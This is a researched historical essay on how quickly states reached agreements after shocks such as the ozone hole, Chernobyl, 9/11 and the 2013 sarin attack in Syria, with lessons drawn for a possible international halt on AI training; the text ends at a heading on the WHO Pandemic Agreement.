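Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can damage DNA and cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable, cheap and non-toxic chemicals that industry used in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foam, and to clean electronics. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, at the University of Michigan, worked out that chlorine in the upper atmosphere could destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades, though they knew of little chlorine at that height. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, identified CFCs as a source. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift upwards until radiation splits them and releases their chlorine.

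The hypothesis was hard to test. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the protocol, recalled in testimony to a Senate committee that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and that the computer models' predictions changed each time scientists refined them (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). His role in the negotiations means he is well informed but not neutral.

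The United States acted before there was proof that CFCs harmed the ozone layer. In 1977 Congress authorised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer and so endanger health, and by 1978 the country had banned CFCs in most spray cans. This shaped the international talks that began in 1982 under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), in which two sides each proposed a rule that would cost them little and their rivals a good deal. The United States joined the Toronto Group, a coalition that by late 1985 also included Canada, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand. The group wanted other countries to ban CFCs in non-essential spray cans too. The European Community (EC) proposed a cap on CFC production capacity, which it had already imposed on itself. Its factories had spare capacity,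 so the cap would have let their output grow for years.

Neither side gave way, and the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which states signed on 22 March 1985, set no limits on any chemical. It provided for research, cooperation and monitoring, and many people were disappointed with it, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. But the conference also passed a resolution that served as the mandate for the Montreal negotiations. It asked UNEP to hold technical workshops on CFCs and then reopen talks on a protocol, aiming to finish in about two years.

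The convention therefore gave the negotiators a legal framework to which they could attach a protocol, but they still lacked what they needed most, an agreed text on limits. They had only two proposals for the limits, and each side had rejected the other's.

### What the British scientists found

On 16 May 1985 *Nature* published *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, by Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey. They reported that ozone over Antarctica in spring had fallen considerably. They had measured it from the ground with Dobson spectrophotometers, which use sunlight to determine how much ozone lies overhead. Air circulation seemed unchanged, so they looked for a chemical cause and suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic atmosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine.

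Estimates of the loss depend on the months and years compared. Benedick puts it at about 40 per cent in September and October, relative to the 1960s. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, give about 30 per cent for the spring at Halley Bay, the main British station. Either figure was startling, because models of the time had suggested total ozone would change only slightly for at least another decade.

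Scientists could have raised the alarm earlier. Benedick repeats a well-known story that American and Japanese satellites missed the hole because their computers threw out readings that low. RealClimate (2017), a website run by climate scientists, disputes this and blames poor communication between research groups. It published a letter that the British team sent to the Americans in October 1983, nineteen months before their paper appeared. Timing the case from publication is reasonable, since governments could hardly respond to a finding they had not heard of, but a shock can begin well before anyone announces it.

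### From the first session to the chairman's draft

The first negotiating session opened in Geneva in December 1986, a year and a half after the paper. Governments used part of that time to hold the workshops that the Vienna conference had requested. American companies also changed their position. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 producers and users, said it would accept international controls.

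The American delegation went to Geneva with objectives that the State Department had approved on 28 November. It wanted an early freeze on emissions, then scheduled cuts of possibly up to 95 per cent, with regular scientific reviews that could change the schedule. The EC, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed strong controls. Benedick attributes the EC's position largely to a few chemical companies, including ICI in Britain and Atochem in France. Executives from these companies sometimes sat on official delegations, and his team once came across an official EC instruction typed on Atochem's letterhead.

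The State Department's *U.S. Position Paper UNEP Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations* (1987), written for the third session, summarises the first two. In December 1986 the delegates agreed that international controls were necessary, but not on which chemicals to control or how to divide the limits between countries. By February 1987, when they met in Vienna, most had accepted the American plan of a freeze followed by cuts. The Americans had also fended off proposals to share out emissions by population and national income, which would have hurt them. The EC was now prepared to cut by 20 per cent. The chairman's text left the figure open, between 10 and 50 per cent.

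The delegates also had to decide what to limit. The Americans proposed "adjusted production", meaning a country's production plus its imports, minus its exports and any amount it destroyed. Under this formula, traded CFCs would count against the importing country's allowance instead of the exporting country's. The protocol eventually limited both production and consumption.

UNEP's executive director, the Egyptian scientist Mostafa Tolba, personally took charge of the third session, held in Geneva from 27 to 30 April. He formed a small group of heads of delegation from the United States, Canada, Norway, the Soviet Union, Japan and, for the EC side, Britain, Denmark, Belgium and the European Commission. According to *Ozone Protection Negotiations* (Negroponte, 1987), a memorandum by Benedick's superior at the State Department, the group produced a draft of the control article that nobody formally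 accepted. Canada, the Nordic countries, Switzerland and New Zealand indicated that it might be too weak, while the EC, Japan and the Soviet Union indicated that it might be too strong. The delegations nevertheless agreed that the final protocol would probably look much like it.

| Text | Freeze at 1986 levels | First cut | Second cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC position, April 1987 | Two years after entry into force | 20% within six years of entry into force | None scheduled |
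| US strategy, April 1987 | Up to two years after entry into force | 20%, two to four years after entry into force | Up to 50%, eight to ten years after entry into force, then up to 95% |
| Chairman's draft, April 1987 | By 1990 | 20% by 1992 | A further 30%, by 1994 if a majority voted for it, or by 1996 unless two-thirds voted against |
| Protocol, September 1987 | From July 1989 | 20% by 1994 | 50% in total by 1999 |

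The National Security Council's *U.S. Negotiating Strategy for UNEP Ozone Protocol Negotiations* gives the American figures. Between April and September, negotiators moved the freeze earlier and both cuts later. With entry into force planned for 1989, the final date for the 50 per cent cut fell at the late end of the American range. The United States got the percentage it wanted for the second step but gave up the third step, and the EC got more time.

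### The dispute in Washington and the last session

The American government nearly abandoned its own position. Officials at the budget office and the Commerce and Interior departments were already arguing for the EC's 20 per cent before the April session, as Negroponte complained to a colleague in *Negotiations to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. After the session, they asked for a cabinet decision. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the resistance. According to Benedick, opponents of controls claimed that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses.

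The State Department argued that retreat would be embarrassing and might not spare American industry, because if the talks failed, the courts would probably force the EPA to restrict CFCs in the United States alone. In May the President's Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out sceptical, estimated in a cost-benefit study that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly a hundred times the cost. It estimated that a further 30 per cent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths.

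Reagan heard both sides on 18 June and wrote in his diary that he did not have the answers. On 24 June he initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified papers. Tolba's small group was due to meet again in Brussels five days later. If Reagan had taken another month, or chosen Hodel's options, the September date would have been in serious doubt.

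By 16 July, after the Brussels meeting, the State Department (1987) was telling the White House that negotiators were well on the way to agreement. A legal group was to put the text in order in early July, and the delegations reconvened in Montreal in September, with the formal conference set for the 14th to the 16th. One American negotiator told ADST that the United States in effect had two delegations there. He said he negotiated the wording of the control article in the open meetings, while Benedick spent most of his time in a back room arguing over the size and date of the cut, which were still blank in the text.

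The list of chemicals was easier to settle. The first proposals had centred on CFC-11 and CFC-12, but the protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals that contain bromine. States agreed to freeze halons but not to cut them. The United States used halons for defence and did not want to go beyond a freeze, according to the Domestic Policy Council's *Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations*.

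### Trade bans and a grace period

A limit on CFCs could have failed if production moved to countries outside the treaty. At the February session the delegates therefore drafted an article on trade with non-parties, which the Americans defended in the later rounds. The State Department's *Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a cable sent to all American embassies a month after the conference, sets out the final terms. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and later of products containing them. They could also extend the restrictions to goods made with the chemicals, such as electronics. They could not help non-parties finance new production. A country that stayed out would therefore lose export markets.

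Developing countries used few CFCs but expected to need more. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early on that ozone was a "rich man's problem" and needed a rich man's solution. The protocol gave developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a ten-year delay before the controls applied. It also let other countries produce slightly more than their limits so that they could keep supplying these developing countries.

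These terms did not persuade every country. India had skipped all the earlier rounds and sent a silent observer to Montreal, and Pakistan had taken no part at all. China's environment director seemed pleased with the text, but China did not sign in Montreal. The protocol also included no dedicated fund for substitutes, so the negotiators had put off the most expensive question, which was how to pay for them. They could do so because the EC, the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union accounted for most of the problem in 1987.

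### Whether the ozone hole hurried the negotiators

Benedick has long maintained that the negotiators left the ozone hole out of their formal discussions because nobody had proved what caused it. In his testimony he says that most scientists thought it was an anomaly that did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. Published work from the period supports his account of the uncertainty. Bowman (1986) found that changes in air circulation had contributed to the fall in ozone, and an official assessment published in 1988 by NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, still compared chemical explanations with ones based on air movements. A large expedition was taking measurements in Antarctica while the delegates met in Montreal, and its organisers released the first results on 30 September, two weeks after the protocol was finished.

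The American papers are consistent with this. The State Department's position paper of April 1987 refers to the risk to the ozone layer in general and does not mention Antarctica. The economists' study, which did much to settle the argument in Washington, counted American deaths from skin cancer.

The delegates all knew about the ozone hole. From late 1985 newspapers printed NASA's satellite maps, which showed it as a patch of bright colour covering all of Antarctica. In July 1987 a team from the State University of New York wrote that chlorine was almost certainly involved. NASA's Robert Watson, who chaired the international scientific assessment, showed pictures of the hole to delegates in Montreal. Some of this probably made it harder for the EC's ministers to defend little more than a freeze. Watson thought the pictures had influenced the European delegates, though he had a personal stake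 in that conclusion.

The dates give less support to the idea that the hole sped up the talks. States had set the 1987 target before they knew of the hole, and they finished on time rather than early. UNEP did not bring the first session forward. The hole may still have prevented a failure or a long delay, since the earlier round had ended in stalemate over controls, but other things had also changed by 1986. American industry had accepted regulation, and European companies faced the prospect that the United States would act alone and restrict their trade. The hole probably did more to deepen the cuts than to speed up the talks.

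### Signature, ratification and the intervals

Twenty-four countries and the EC signed the protocol on the day they adopted it. Negotiators had disputed the conditions for entry into force since December. The draft had called for nine ratifications, the Soviet Union wanted eleven, and the Americans wanted a guarantee that the ratifying states included the main producers and users. The final text set 1 January 1989 as the earliest date for entry into force. It required eleven ratifications by states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so no large consumer would have to cut its use while most of the others stayed outside.

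The State Department called this a tight schedule and asked its embassies to press governments to start ratifying at once. Meanwhile, the EPA was preparing the domestic rules, with a proposal due in December 1987 and a final rule in August 1988. The National Security Archive says Reagan sent the protocol to Congress in April 1988. That date is probably wrong, because a Senate committee had already reported on the protocol on 19 February, and EPA's *Montreal Protocol*, a list of documents, dates Reagan's statement on ratification to December 1987. He more likely completed ratification in April, after the Senate consented unanimously. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989 as planned.

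| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC hypothesis to adopted text | 1974 | 16 September 1987 | 13 years |
| Mandate to adopted text | 22 March 1985 | 16 September 1987 | 908 days (2 years 6 months) |
| Shock to first session | 16 May 1985 | December 1986 | about 18 months |
| First session to adopted text | December 1986 | 16 September 1987 | about 9 months |
| Chairman's draft to adopted text | 30 April 1987 | 16 September 1987 | 139 days (4½ months) |
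| Shock to adopted text | 16 May 1985 | 16 September 1987 | 853 days (2 years 4 months) |
| Signature to entry into force | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 473 days (15 months) |
| Shock to entry into force | 16 May 1985 | 1 January 1989 | 1,326 days (3 years 7 months) |

The interval from shock to treaty text was longer than after the *Titanic* (645 days) or the Cuban Missile Crisis (270 days). About two-thirds of it passed before the decisive talks opened, compared with about nine-tenths in those cases. The nine months of sessions are a useful guide to how long talks on an AI halt might take, because the delegates had to agree on limits for a profitable industry and began without an accepted draft of those limits. However, they already had a convention, a mandate and several years of familiarity with one another's positions. They also did not need inspectors, and the protocol relied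 on governments to report their own production and trade. Self-reporting would be a weak basis for an agreement between rivals who suspected each other of training AI in secret.

### How a modest text became a strong one

The negotiators could settle for 50 per cent in 1987 partly because they had made the figure easy to change. The protocol required regular scientific reviews and allowed the parties to change the size or date of the cuts for chemicals already on the list through an "adjustment". The parties were to try for consensus, but as a last resort a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of those chemicals could decide. An adjustment binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice. An amendment, which the parties use for changes such as adding new chemicals,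 binds only the states that ratify it.

The parties needed the procedure sooner than they had expected. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and that CFCs and halons had caused the losses there and over Antarctica. The models behind the protocol had underestimated the losses. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that in September, three months before the protocol took effect, the head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, called for a complete phase-out.

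The parties met in London in June 1990 to tighten the protocol and address the question of money, which they had put off in Montreal. The month before, the United States had said it would oppose any requirement for extra aid to poorer countries, and according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), the meeting's success was still in considerable doubt a week beforehand. The parties agreed to phase out CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride, and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. They later brought the dates forward again, and the list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90.

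States moved from a 50 per cent cut in CFCs to a full phase-out in 33 months, whereas they took 33 years after the Limited Test Ban Treaty to open a comprehensive test ban for signature. The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure explains only part of the difference. The evidence against CFCs grew stronger after 1987, while underground nuclear tests dropped out of public view. The protocol also made tighter limits cheaper by giving companies a reason to develop substitutes. Four months after it was signed, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair in Washington for alternatives to CFCs.

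Negotiators in a hurry could copy this method for an AI halt by agreeing on a training threshold that the parties could later lower by vote. The first threshold might be too high to stop the training that had caused the alarm. The few more years of CFC production allowed under the 1987 protocol did lasting harm, but the parties still had time to tighten the limits.

### The Kigali Amendment and the value of a ready draft

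Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009 the island states of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed amending the Montreal Protocol to reduce HFCs. The United States, Canada and Mexico proposed a similar amendment the same year. The parties adopted an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019.

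Wilkinson and colleagues cite this case in support of preparing AI treaties in advance. They write that the American-led draft was ready years before governments were politically aligned, and that having it led to a faster agreement once they were. The draft was ready early, but agreement took another seven years, so the case does not simply show that advance drafting produces fast treaties. India, China and several Gulf states resisted the draft for much of that time, arguing in part that gases harmless to ozone belonged in the climate negotiations, an objection that no draft could have removed.

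The second half is plausible but hard to test. In Dubai in November 2015, the parties agreed to work towards an amendment in 2016, and they adopted one in Kigali about eleven months later. That was slightly longer than the nine months of sessions before Montreal, when the delegates had no accepted control article to start from. The comparison is rough, because the Kigali talks involved nearly every country and ended with separate timetables for different groups. The Kigali delegates also had the fund, the scientific panels and nearly three decades of practice under the protocol, any of which may have saved more time than the draft.

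The Kigali Amendment did not follow a sudden shock either, so it provides little evidence about negotiations in a crisis. As with the limited test ban, a ready draft could save time only after opposing governments had changed their minds.

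## Agreements reached within weeks or months: Chernobyl in 1986, terrorist financing in 2001, Syria in 2013

States adopted two conventions 153 days after the Chernobyl reactor accident. The UN Security Council ordered every state to act against terrorist financing 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A binding plan for destroying Syria's chemical weapons was in place 37 days after a nerve gas attack near Damascus in 2013. Only the Chernobyl case was a treaty negotiation in the usual sense. In 2001 the Council gave an order, and in 2013 Syria joined a treaty that other states had finished two decades earlier.

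| | Chernobyl | Terrorist financing | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 26 April 1986 | 11 September 2001 | 21 August 2013 |
| Agreed text | 15 August 1986 (111 days) | 28 September 2001 (17 days) | 27 September 2013 (37 days) |
| Adoption | 26 September 1986 (153 days) | 28 September 2001 (17 days) | 27 September 2013 (37 days) |
| First binding effect | 27 October 1986 (184 days) | 28 September 2001 (17 days) | 27 September 2013 (37 days) |
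| First outside check | None required | National reports due 27 December 2001 (107 days) | Inspectors in Damascus, 1 October 2013 (41 days) |
| Main prior text | IAEA guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Financing convention of 1999 | Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 |

### Chernobyl: from the accident to two conventions

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident, which angered many Western governments. In early May Australia proposed two agreements, one on early warning and one on emergency help. On 14 May, less than three weeks after the accident, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear power, even though his government had the most reason to resist new rules.

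The negotiations took place at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the UN that promotes civil nuclear power and inspects nuclear materials. Its Board of Governors authorized them on 21 May, 25 days after the accident. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1986), the Board asked for a group of government experts, open to all members, to draft two agreements that took account of guidelines the agency had already published. On 13 June the Board also requested a special session of the General Conference, in which every member has a seat. The IAEA's *Provisional Agenda* (1986) set the opening for 24 September, which gave the experts a deadline before their first meeting.

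Experts from 62 states worked in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. The official record, IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), shows that the agency's staff had drafted both conventions by the time they met. The Australian expert called the drafts "invaluable". Three working groups revised them, and by 13 August both were in their third revision. At the final meeting on 15 August, which lasted less than two hours, the experts agreed on both texts by consensus.

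Approval took the remaining six weeks. The Board passed the texts on without changes on 22 September, and the General Conference adopted them on 26 September. The assistance convention, as printed in the United Nations' *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1987), follows the experts' draft almost word for word. Negotiation therefore took 86 days from the mandate. The experts' meeting took up the last 26 of those days, counting both its first and last days.

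### What came from the guidelines

The IAEA had been working on emergency assistance for decades before Chernobyl. In 1964 its General Conference asked for help in arranging emergency assistance agreements, and in 1967 the agency sent its members model texts, according to the IAEA Bulletin. Few states used them. In 1982 the agency asked governments how they would cope with a major radiation accident, and 44 of the 56 that answered indicated they might need outside help, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress.

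The IAEA's Board returned to the subject in February 1982. One group of experts recommended standard terms for emergency help, and a second wrote them in April 1983. The agency published them in January 1984 as *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident*. Another group met in May 1984 to consider when a state should warn its neighbours, and the agency published its work in January 1985 as *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*. Soviet experts took part in both efforts. The two documents were short and non-binding, but preparing them took almost three years.

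The table matches the guidelines with the articles that resemble them most closely.

| Subject | Guidelines | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Which accidents to report | 1985, paragraph 3.1 | Notification, article 1 |
| What information to give | 1985, paragraphs 4.3.2 to 4.3.4 | Notification, article 5 |
| Contact points available day and night | 1985, section 4.2 | Notification, article 7 |
| Who directs foreign teams | 1984, section 2 | Assistance, article 3 |
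| Contact points for requests and offers | 1984, section 3 | Assistance, article 4 |
| Confidentiality and public statements | 1984, section 4 | Assistance, article 6 |
| Who pays | 1984, section 5 | Assistance, article 7 |
| Immunities, taxes and equipment | 1984, sections 7 and 8 | Assistance, article 8 |
| Passage through third countries | 1984, paragraph 7.4 | Assistance, article 9 |
| Claims for damage caused by helpers | 1984, section 6 | Assistance, article 10 |
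| Ending the assistance | 1984, section 9 | Assistance, article 11 |
| Disputes | 1984, section 10 | Assistance, article 13 |

The clearest borrowing is the test for which accidents count. The 1985 guidelines covered an actual or potential release of radioactive material that had crossed a border, or might cross one, and "could be of radiological safety significance". Article 1 of the notification convention uses the same phrase and almost the same test, and adds a list of the facilities it covers. The convention also kept the guidelines' list of facts to report, including the nature of the accident, the weather conditions, the monitoring results and the protective measures taken.

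In the conventions, the experts gave the agency a central part in passing on warnings and requests, whereas the guidelines had been meant mainly for neighbouring states making their own arrangements. Under the 1984 text, the country receiving help was to pay for it unless the two sides agreed otherwise. The assistance convention also provides for free help and requires donors to consider the needs of developing countries. Its dispute provisions were weaker than those in the guidelines, because a state could opt out of arbitration and the International Court of Justice.

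The most important change was to make notification mandatory. Under the notification convention a state "shall" notify affected countries, whereas the guidelines had used "should". The Swedish expert pointed out that no earlier multilateral treaty had imposed such a duty. The assistance convention is much less demanding. A state that receives a request must decide promptly and reply, but it may refuse.

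The text existed before the accident, but governments were not willing to be bound by it until afterwards. The American expert reminded the meeting that his government had made a proposal in 1981 and that other governments had not been ready to adopt such conventions until the last few months. The effect of the shock is therefore clearer here than for the Montreal Protocol, where states had set their target before anyone published the discovery of the ozone hole.

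### What the experts left out

The hardest dispute was over nuclear weapons. Many delegations wanted states to report any accident that sent radioactivity across a border, whatever its source. Two of the five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States, opposed this. Until the day before the final meeting, the American expert had instructions to oppose any reference to weapons, even an implicit one. Iran's expert had said he would block consensus.

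The chairman, the Dutch ambassador van Gorkom, found a compromise on the last day. A new article 3 says states "may notify" other accidents to limit their radiological consequences. It creates no duty, but the Americans accepted it, and Iran withdrew its threat. The Indian expert complained that the conventions had "congenital defects", then joined the consensus. At the September conference, all five nuclear-weapon states pledged to disclose a weapons accident that seemed likely to affect a neighbour, according to the Los Angeles Times article *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

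The convention also left the threshold for reporting loose. The state where the accident happens judges whether radioactivity may cross the border and whether it could affect safety there. Switzerland, Italy and Austria had proposed a firmer trigger, under which a state that took emergency measures to protect its own people would have to warn others. The 1985 guidelines had a similar provision for plants near a border. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet investigation, blamed the three-day delay in reporting Chernobyl on officials' failure to grasp the scale of the accident and to realise that contamination would leave the country. If he was right, a government in the same position could have waited just as long without clearly breaking the new convention.

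The experts also dropped the 1985 section on joint planning, which had recommended shared emergency plans, exercises and compatible protective measures. Iran tried to add a reference to advance planning to the article on bilateral arrangements, but the United States objected. The conventions did not settle who should pay for damage abroad. West European governments estimated their losses from Chernobyl in the hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly from contaminated food, and the Soviet Union refused to discuss compensation. Luxembourg's expert said his government was very unlikely to sign the assistance convention because it left out responsibility for the accident.

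Some defects look like the result of haste. Argentina's expert noted that the two conventions defined an accident differently even though the same people had written them. He also noted that a contaminated country belonging to neither the agency nor the convention would receive the first warning, but that the agency had no duty to send it the detailed information that followed. Several experts asked for a proper definition of "radiological safety significance", and the chairman called common terminology a high priority for later work.

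### Entry into force, and the eight-year wait for safety rules

The experts made it easy for the conventions to enter into force. Each needed only three states to consent to be bound, and a state could do so by signing, unless it signed subject to ratification. Fifty states signed on the first day. Three of them bound themselves to the notification convention at once, and it entered into force on 27 October 1986, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

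The assistance convention entered into force on 26 February 1987, after the Soviet Union ratified it along with its republics Ukraine and Byelorussia, which had their own seats at the UN. Norway was the only other state bound at that point. Nine states, including China, West Germany and Britain, had declared on signing that they would apply it provisionally.

These dates make the conventions look more widely binding than they were. The United States signed both on the first day but ratified them only in 1988. The notification convention later grew, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including a few international organisations. A low threshold for entry into force works for a warning system because each new member makes it more useful and no member gives up much by joining early. An AI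 halt that entered into force among three minor states would stop very little training.

Neither convention set rules for building or running reactors. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers the reactors themselves, on 17 June 1994, 2,974 days (more than eight years) after the accident, and it did not enter into force until October 1996. Wilkinson and colleagues cite Chernobyl as a disaster that produced agreement on nuclear safety norms, which is fair over the longer run but obscures the timing. Chernobyl was also not the only cause, because by 1994 the Soviet Union had collapsed and Western governments were worried about the old reactors it had left behind.

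The 1994 convention covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party must have a regulator separate from the bodies promoting nuclear power, make plant operators primarily responsible for safety, and assess safety before a plant starts up and throughout its life. It must also make all reasonably practicable safety improvements to existing plants. If a plant cannot be brought up to standard, the government should plan to close it as soon as practically possible, but may consider the country's energy needs when choosing the date. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000.

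Even after eight years, states did not accept inspectors with power to enforce these rules. Instead, they report on their own plants and question one another's reports at review meetings. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, they chose a non-binding declaration over an amendment. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which provides extra money for victims of a nuclear accident, took longer still and dates from 1997. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation*, a state with a nuclear plant can join only if it has also joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

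The 153 days are therefore a reasonable guide to how fast governments might agree to warn each other about a dangerous AI incident, but a poor guide to how fast they might agree to a halt, because a halt would restrict the activity itself. In the nuclear case, restrictions took many times longer, and the ones states finally accepted still let them keep running their reactors.

### Resolution 1373: seventeen days, and no ratification

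The Security Council can act faster than a treaty conference because it has only fifteen members and its decisions bind all UN members. Article 25 of the UN Charter commits states to carry out these decisions, so they do not have to sign or ratify them. Chapter VII allows the Council to order measures once it has found a threat to international peace. Such a decision needs nine votes and no veto by any of the five permanent members.

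On 12 September 2001, the day after hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1368, calling the attacks a threat to peace. On 28 September, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 in a meeting that lasted a few minutes. The Council ordered all states to make it a crime to fund terrorist acts, to freeze the assets of people who commit them, and to deny those people safe haven. States had 90 days to report their actions to a new Counter-Terrorism Committee made up of all the Council's members.

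Much of Resolution 1373 came from the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism. The General Assembly had assigned the drafting to a committee in December 1998, which worked from a French proposal, and adopted the text on 9 December 1999. The convention needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, and on the day of the attacks it had four. The resolution's description of the offence closely follows the convention's. Both cover the wilful provision or collection of funds, by any means, directly or indirectly, with the intention or knowledge that they will be used for terrorism. The Security Council had also ordered asset freezes before, including against the Taliban in 1999, but only against particular targets.

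The Council copied only parts of the convention into Resolution 1373. The convention defines the acts whose financing it bans, chiefly violence meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government. It also guarantees fair treatment to anyone in custody. The resolution orders states to suppress "terrorist acts" without defining them, so each government could apply its own definition, including to its political opponents. The Council did not explicitly tell states that their counter-terrorism measures had to comply with human rights law until Resolution 1456, in January 2003.

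Leaving out a definition of terrorism probably saved a lot of time. States had argued for decades over whether the term should include armed struggle against foreign occupation, and they still have not agreed on a general convention. States negotiating an AI halt could not postpone its central definition, because if each government set its own limit on training, those with the most to gain would set the highest limits.

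Many lawyers objected that the Council was making law for the world. They argued that the Charter gives it power to deal with particular threats, and that general rules with no end date should come from treaties each state is free to refuse. Parliaments also had to carry out duties they had never debated. The case for the resolution is that the Charter does not limit the Council to one country or one conflict, and that governments broadly accepted the resolution. All UN members had sent the committee at least one report by 2003.

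Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, introduced the Chernobyl conventions to legal readers in *International Atomic Energy Agency* (1986). In his 2002 article *The Security Council Starts Legislating*, he accepted that the Council had done something new by legislating, and thought this power could be useful if used prudently. In September 2003, President Bush asked the Council to use it again, to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists. Other governments insisted on an open debate, and several complained that fifteen states should not legislate for the rest. The Council adopted the measure as Resolution 1540 in April 2004, seven months after Bush's request.

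Resolution 1373 also helped the financing convention by calling on states to join it. The convention entered into force on 10 April 2002, seven months after the attacks. States still had to pass laws, train officials and supervise banks, so the 17 days it took to create the duty are a poor guide to when money stopped reaching terrorists.

China and the United States are permanent members of the UN Security Council and can veto its resolutions, so the Council could not impose an AI halt on either of them. If the two had already agreed on a halt, and the other three permanent members did not object, a resolution could extend it to the rest of the world in days.

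### Syria: joining a treaty instead of negotiating one

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, hit suburbs of Damascus held by opponents of President Bashar al-Assad. They killed hundreds of people, and the American government put the toll at more than 1,400. The United States blamed Assad's forces and prepared to bomb them. On 9 September Secretary of State John Kerry said Assad could avoid an attack by handing over his chemical weapons, though Kerry did not expect him to do so. Russia, Assad's main ally, took up the idea the same day.

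Kerry and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, met in Geneva from 12 to 14 September and agreed on a framework of a few pages. Syria would list its weapons within a week and inspectors would have access to every site. The equipment for making the weapons would be destroyed by November, and the weapons would be gone by mid-2014. Syria deposited its accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention on the last day of the talks, 24 days after the attack.

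Because Syria was joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, Kerry and Lavrov had to settle little more than the timetable and the terms of access. States had spent more than a decade negotiating the convention before signing it in January 1993, and it had been in force since 1997. It defined a chemical weapon, set out what a new member had to declare, and gave inspectors detailed rules for checking the declaration. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, had sixteen years of experience.

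The convention would normally have bound Syria only from 14 October, 30 days after it acceded, but Syria promised to apply it provisionally until then. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a destruction plan with much shorter deadlines than the convention's, and within hours the Security Council made the plan binding in Resolution 2118.

The United States and Russia left out the issues that would have divided them. Resolution 2118 did not identify who had fired the rockets or refer the attack to the International Criminal Court. It provided for measures under Chapter VII if Syria broke the terms, but imposing them would require another vote, which Russia could veto. The conventional war continued after the resolution passed.

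The first OPCW team reached Damascus on 1 October, four days after the decision. Destruction of equipment began on 6 October. By the end of the month Syria had put its declared production equipment out of use, a day ahead of the deadline, although inspectors could not safely visit two of the 23 declared sites.

Removing the chemicals took longer. Syria had declared about 1,300 tonnes, and trucks had to carry them through a civil war to the port of Latakia. Syria missed the deadlines of December and February, and the last shipment left on 23 June 2014, 306 days after the attack. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea. The removal almost certainly kept a large quantity of nerve agent and mustard gas out of later battles.

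The 2013 agreement did not end Syria's chemical weapons programme. In 2014 the OPCW formed a team to examine gaps in Syria's declaration, and Syria then repeatedly amended it, adding facilities and chemicals it had left out. In April 2017 sarin killed scores of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. OPCW investigators later attributed other attacks to the Syrian air force, including a chlorine attack in Douma in 2018. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights.

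Speed was only partly to blame. A government that wanted to hide weapons could also have done so during a longer negotiation, perhaps more thoroughly, and the convention relies on each new member's own declaration however long it takes to join. But the timetable rewarded Syria for handing over what it had listed, and inspectors had only weeks to check the list before destruction of the equipment began. They could more easily confirm that the declared stockpile was gone than show that nothing else existed.

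After Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to cooperate. In 2025 the OPCW said that more than 100 further sites might have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme.

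## The WHO Pandemic Agreement after COVID-19, 2020 to 2026

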